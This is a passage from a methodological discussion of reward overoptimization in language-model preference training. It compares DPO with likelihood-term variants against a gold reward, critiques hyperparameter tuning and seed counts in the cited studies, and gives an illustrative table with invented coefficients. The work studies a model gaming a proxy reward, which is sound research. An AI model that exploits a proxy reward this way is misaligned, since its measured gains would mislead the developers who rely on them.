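This error could favour a likelihood term or count against it. In Fisch and colleagues' study, the oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, so an anchor that kept summaries short would lower the oracle reward even if readers liked the summaries just as well. But when the gold model picks the chosen responses, copying them raises the gold reward, though people might not rate the results as highly.

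Noise-free labels also make the chosen responses a cleaner anchor than real annotators would provide. Coste and colleagues corrected for this by flipping labels at random. Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. Those reversals fall mostly on pairs with similar rewards, so they would degrade the anchor less than the same number of random flips.

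Coste and colleagues chose the KL coefficient for each method by its final performance, and Aouad and colleagues set the amount of optimization at the observed peak of the gold reward. This tuning is reasonable for learning what is achievable, but a developer has no gold reward with which to pick λ. It also favours methods with more settings to search. Suppose DPO is tried with seven values of β, DPO plus NLL is tried with the same seven values and four weights for each, and all 28 combinations are equally good. The best of 28 random results exceeds the best of seven by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, so the NLL term would appear to help. Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes the bias that comes from the choice of prompts, but removing the bias that comes from differences between runs requires retraining the selected models.

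It is most important to distinguish a gain at equal KL divergence from a gain at the end of training. The table uses the reinforcement-learning curve with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.5 for the run without a likelihood term. One hypothetical likelihood term only slows the model's movement along that curve, and another raises a to 1.1 without slowing the model.

| Run | KL at the end | Gold reward at the end | Gold reward at KL = 9 | Peak gold reward |
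|---|---|---|---|---|
| No likelihood term | 36 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Term that only slows the model | 9 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Term that raises the curve | 36 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 1.66 |

The term that only slows the model looks best at the end of training, but training without it and stopping earlier would have achieved the same result. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty behaved this way. The term that raises the true-reward curve is more useful to a developer who knows when to stop. Liu and colleagues compared DPO and RPO after a fixed number of epochs, so the gains they measured with a judge could come from either effect.

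Slowing the model still helps in practice, because the peak is hard to see without a gold reward and can come within the first quarter of an epoch. But researchers should report all three figures. The peak matters most for comparing losses, because a likelihood term penalizes forward KL while the horizontal axis usually shows reverse KL, so two models at the same point on that axis may have changed in different ways.

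Each setting also needs several training runs. Coste and colleagues averaged three PPO seeds in their main comparison. With three seeds per method, the difference between two methods' averages must exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the usual 5% level. DPO may need more than three seeds. When Rafailov and colleagues repeated it on a toy problem with a single preference pair, the probabilities of the possible sequences varied noticeably between runs.
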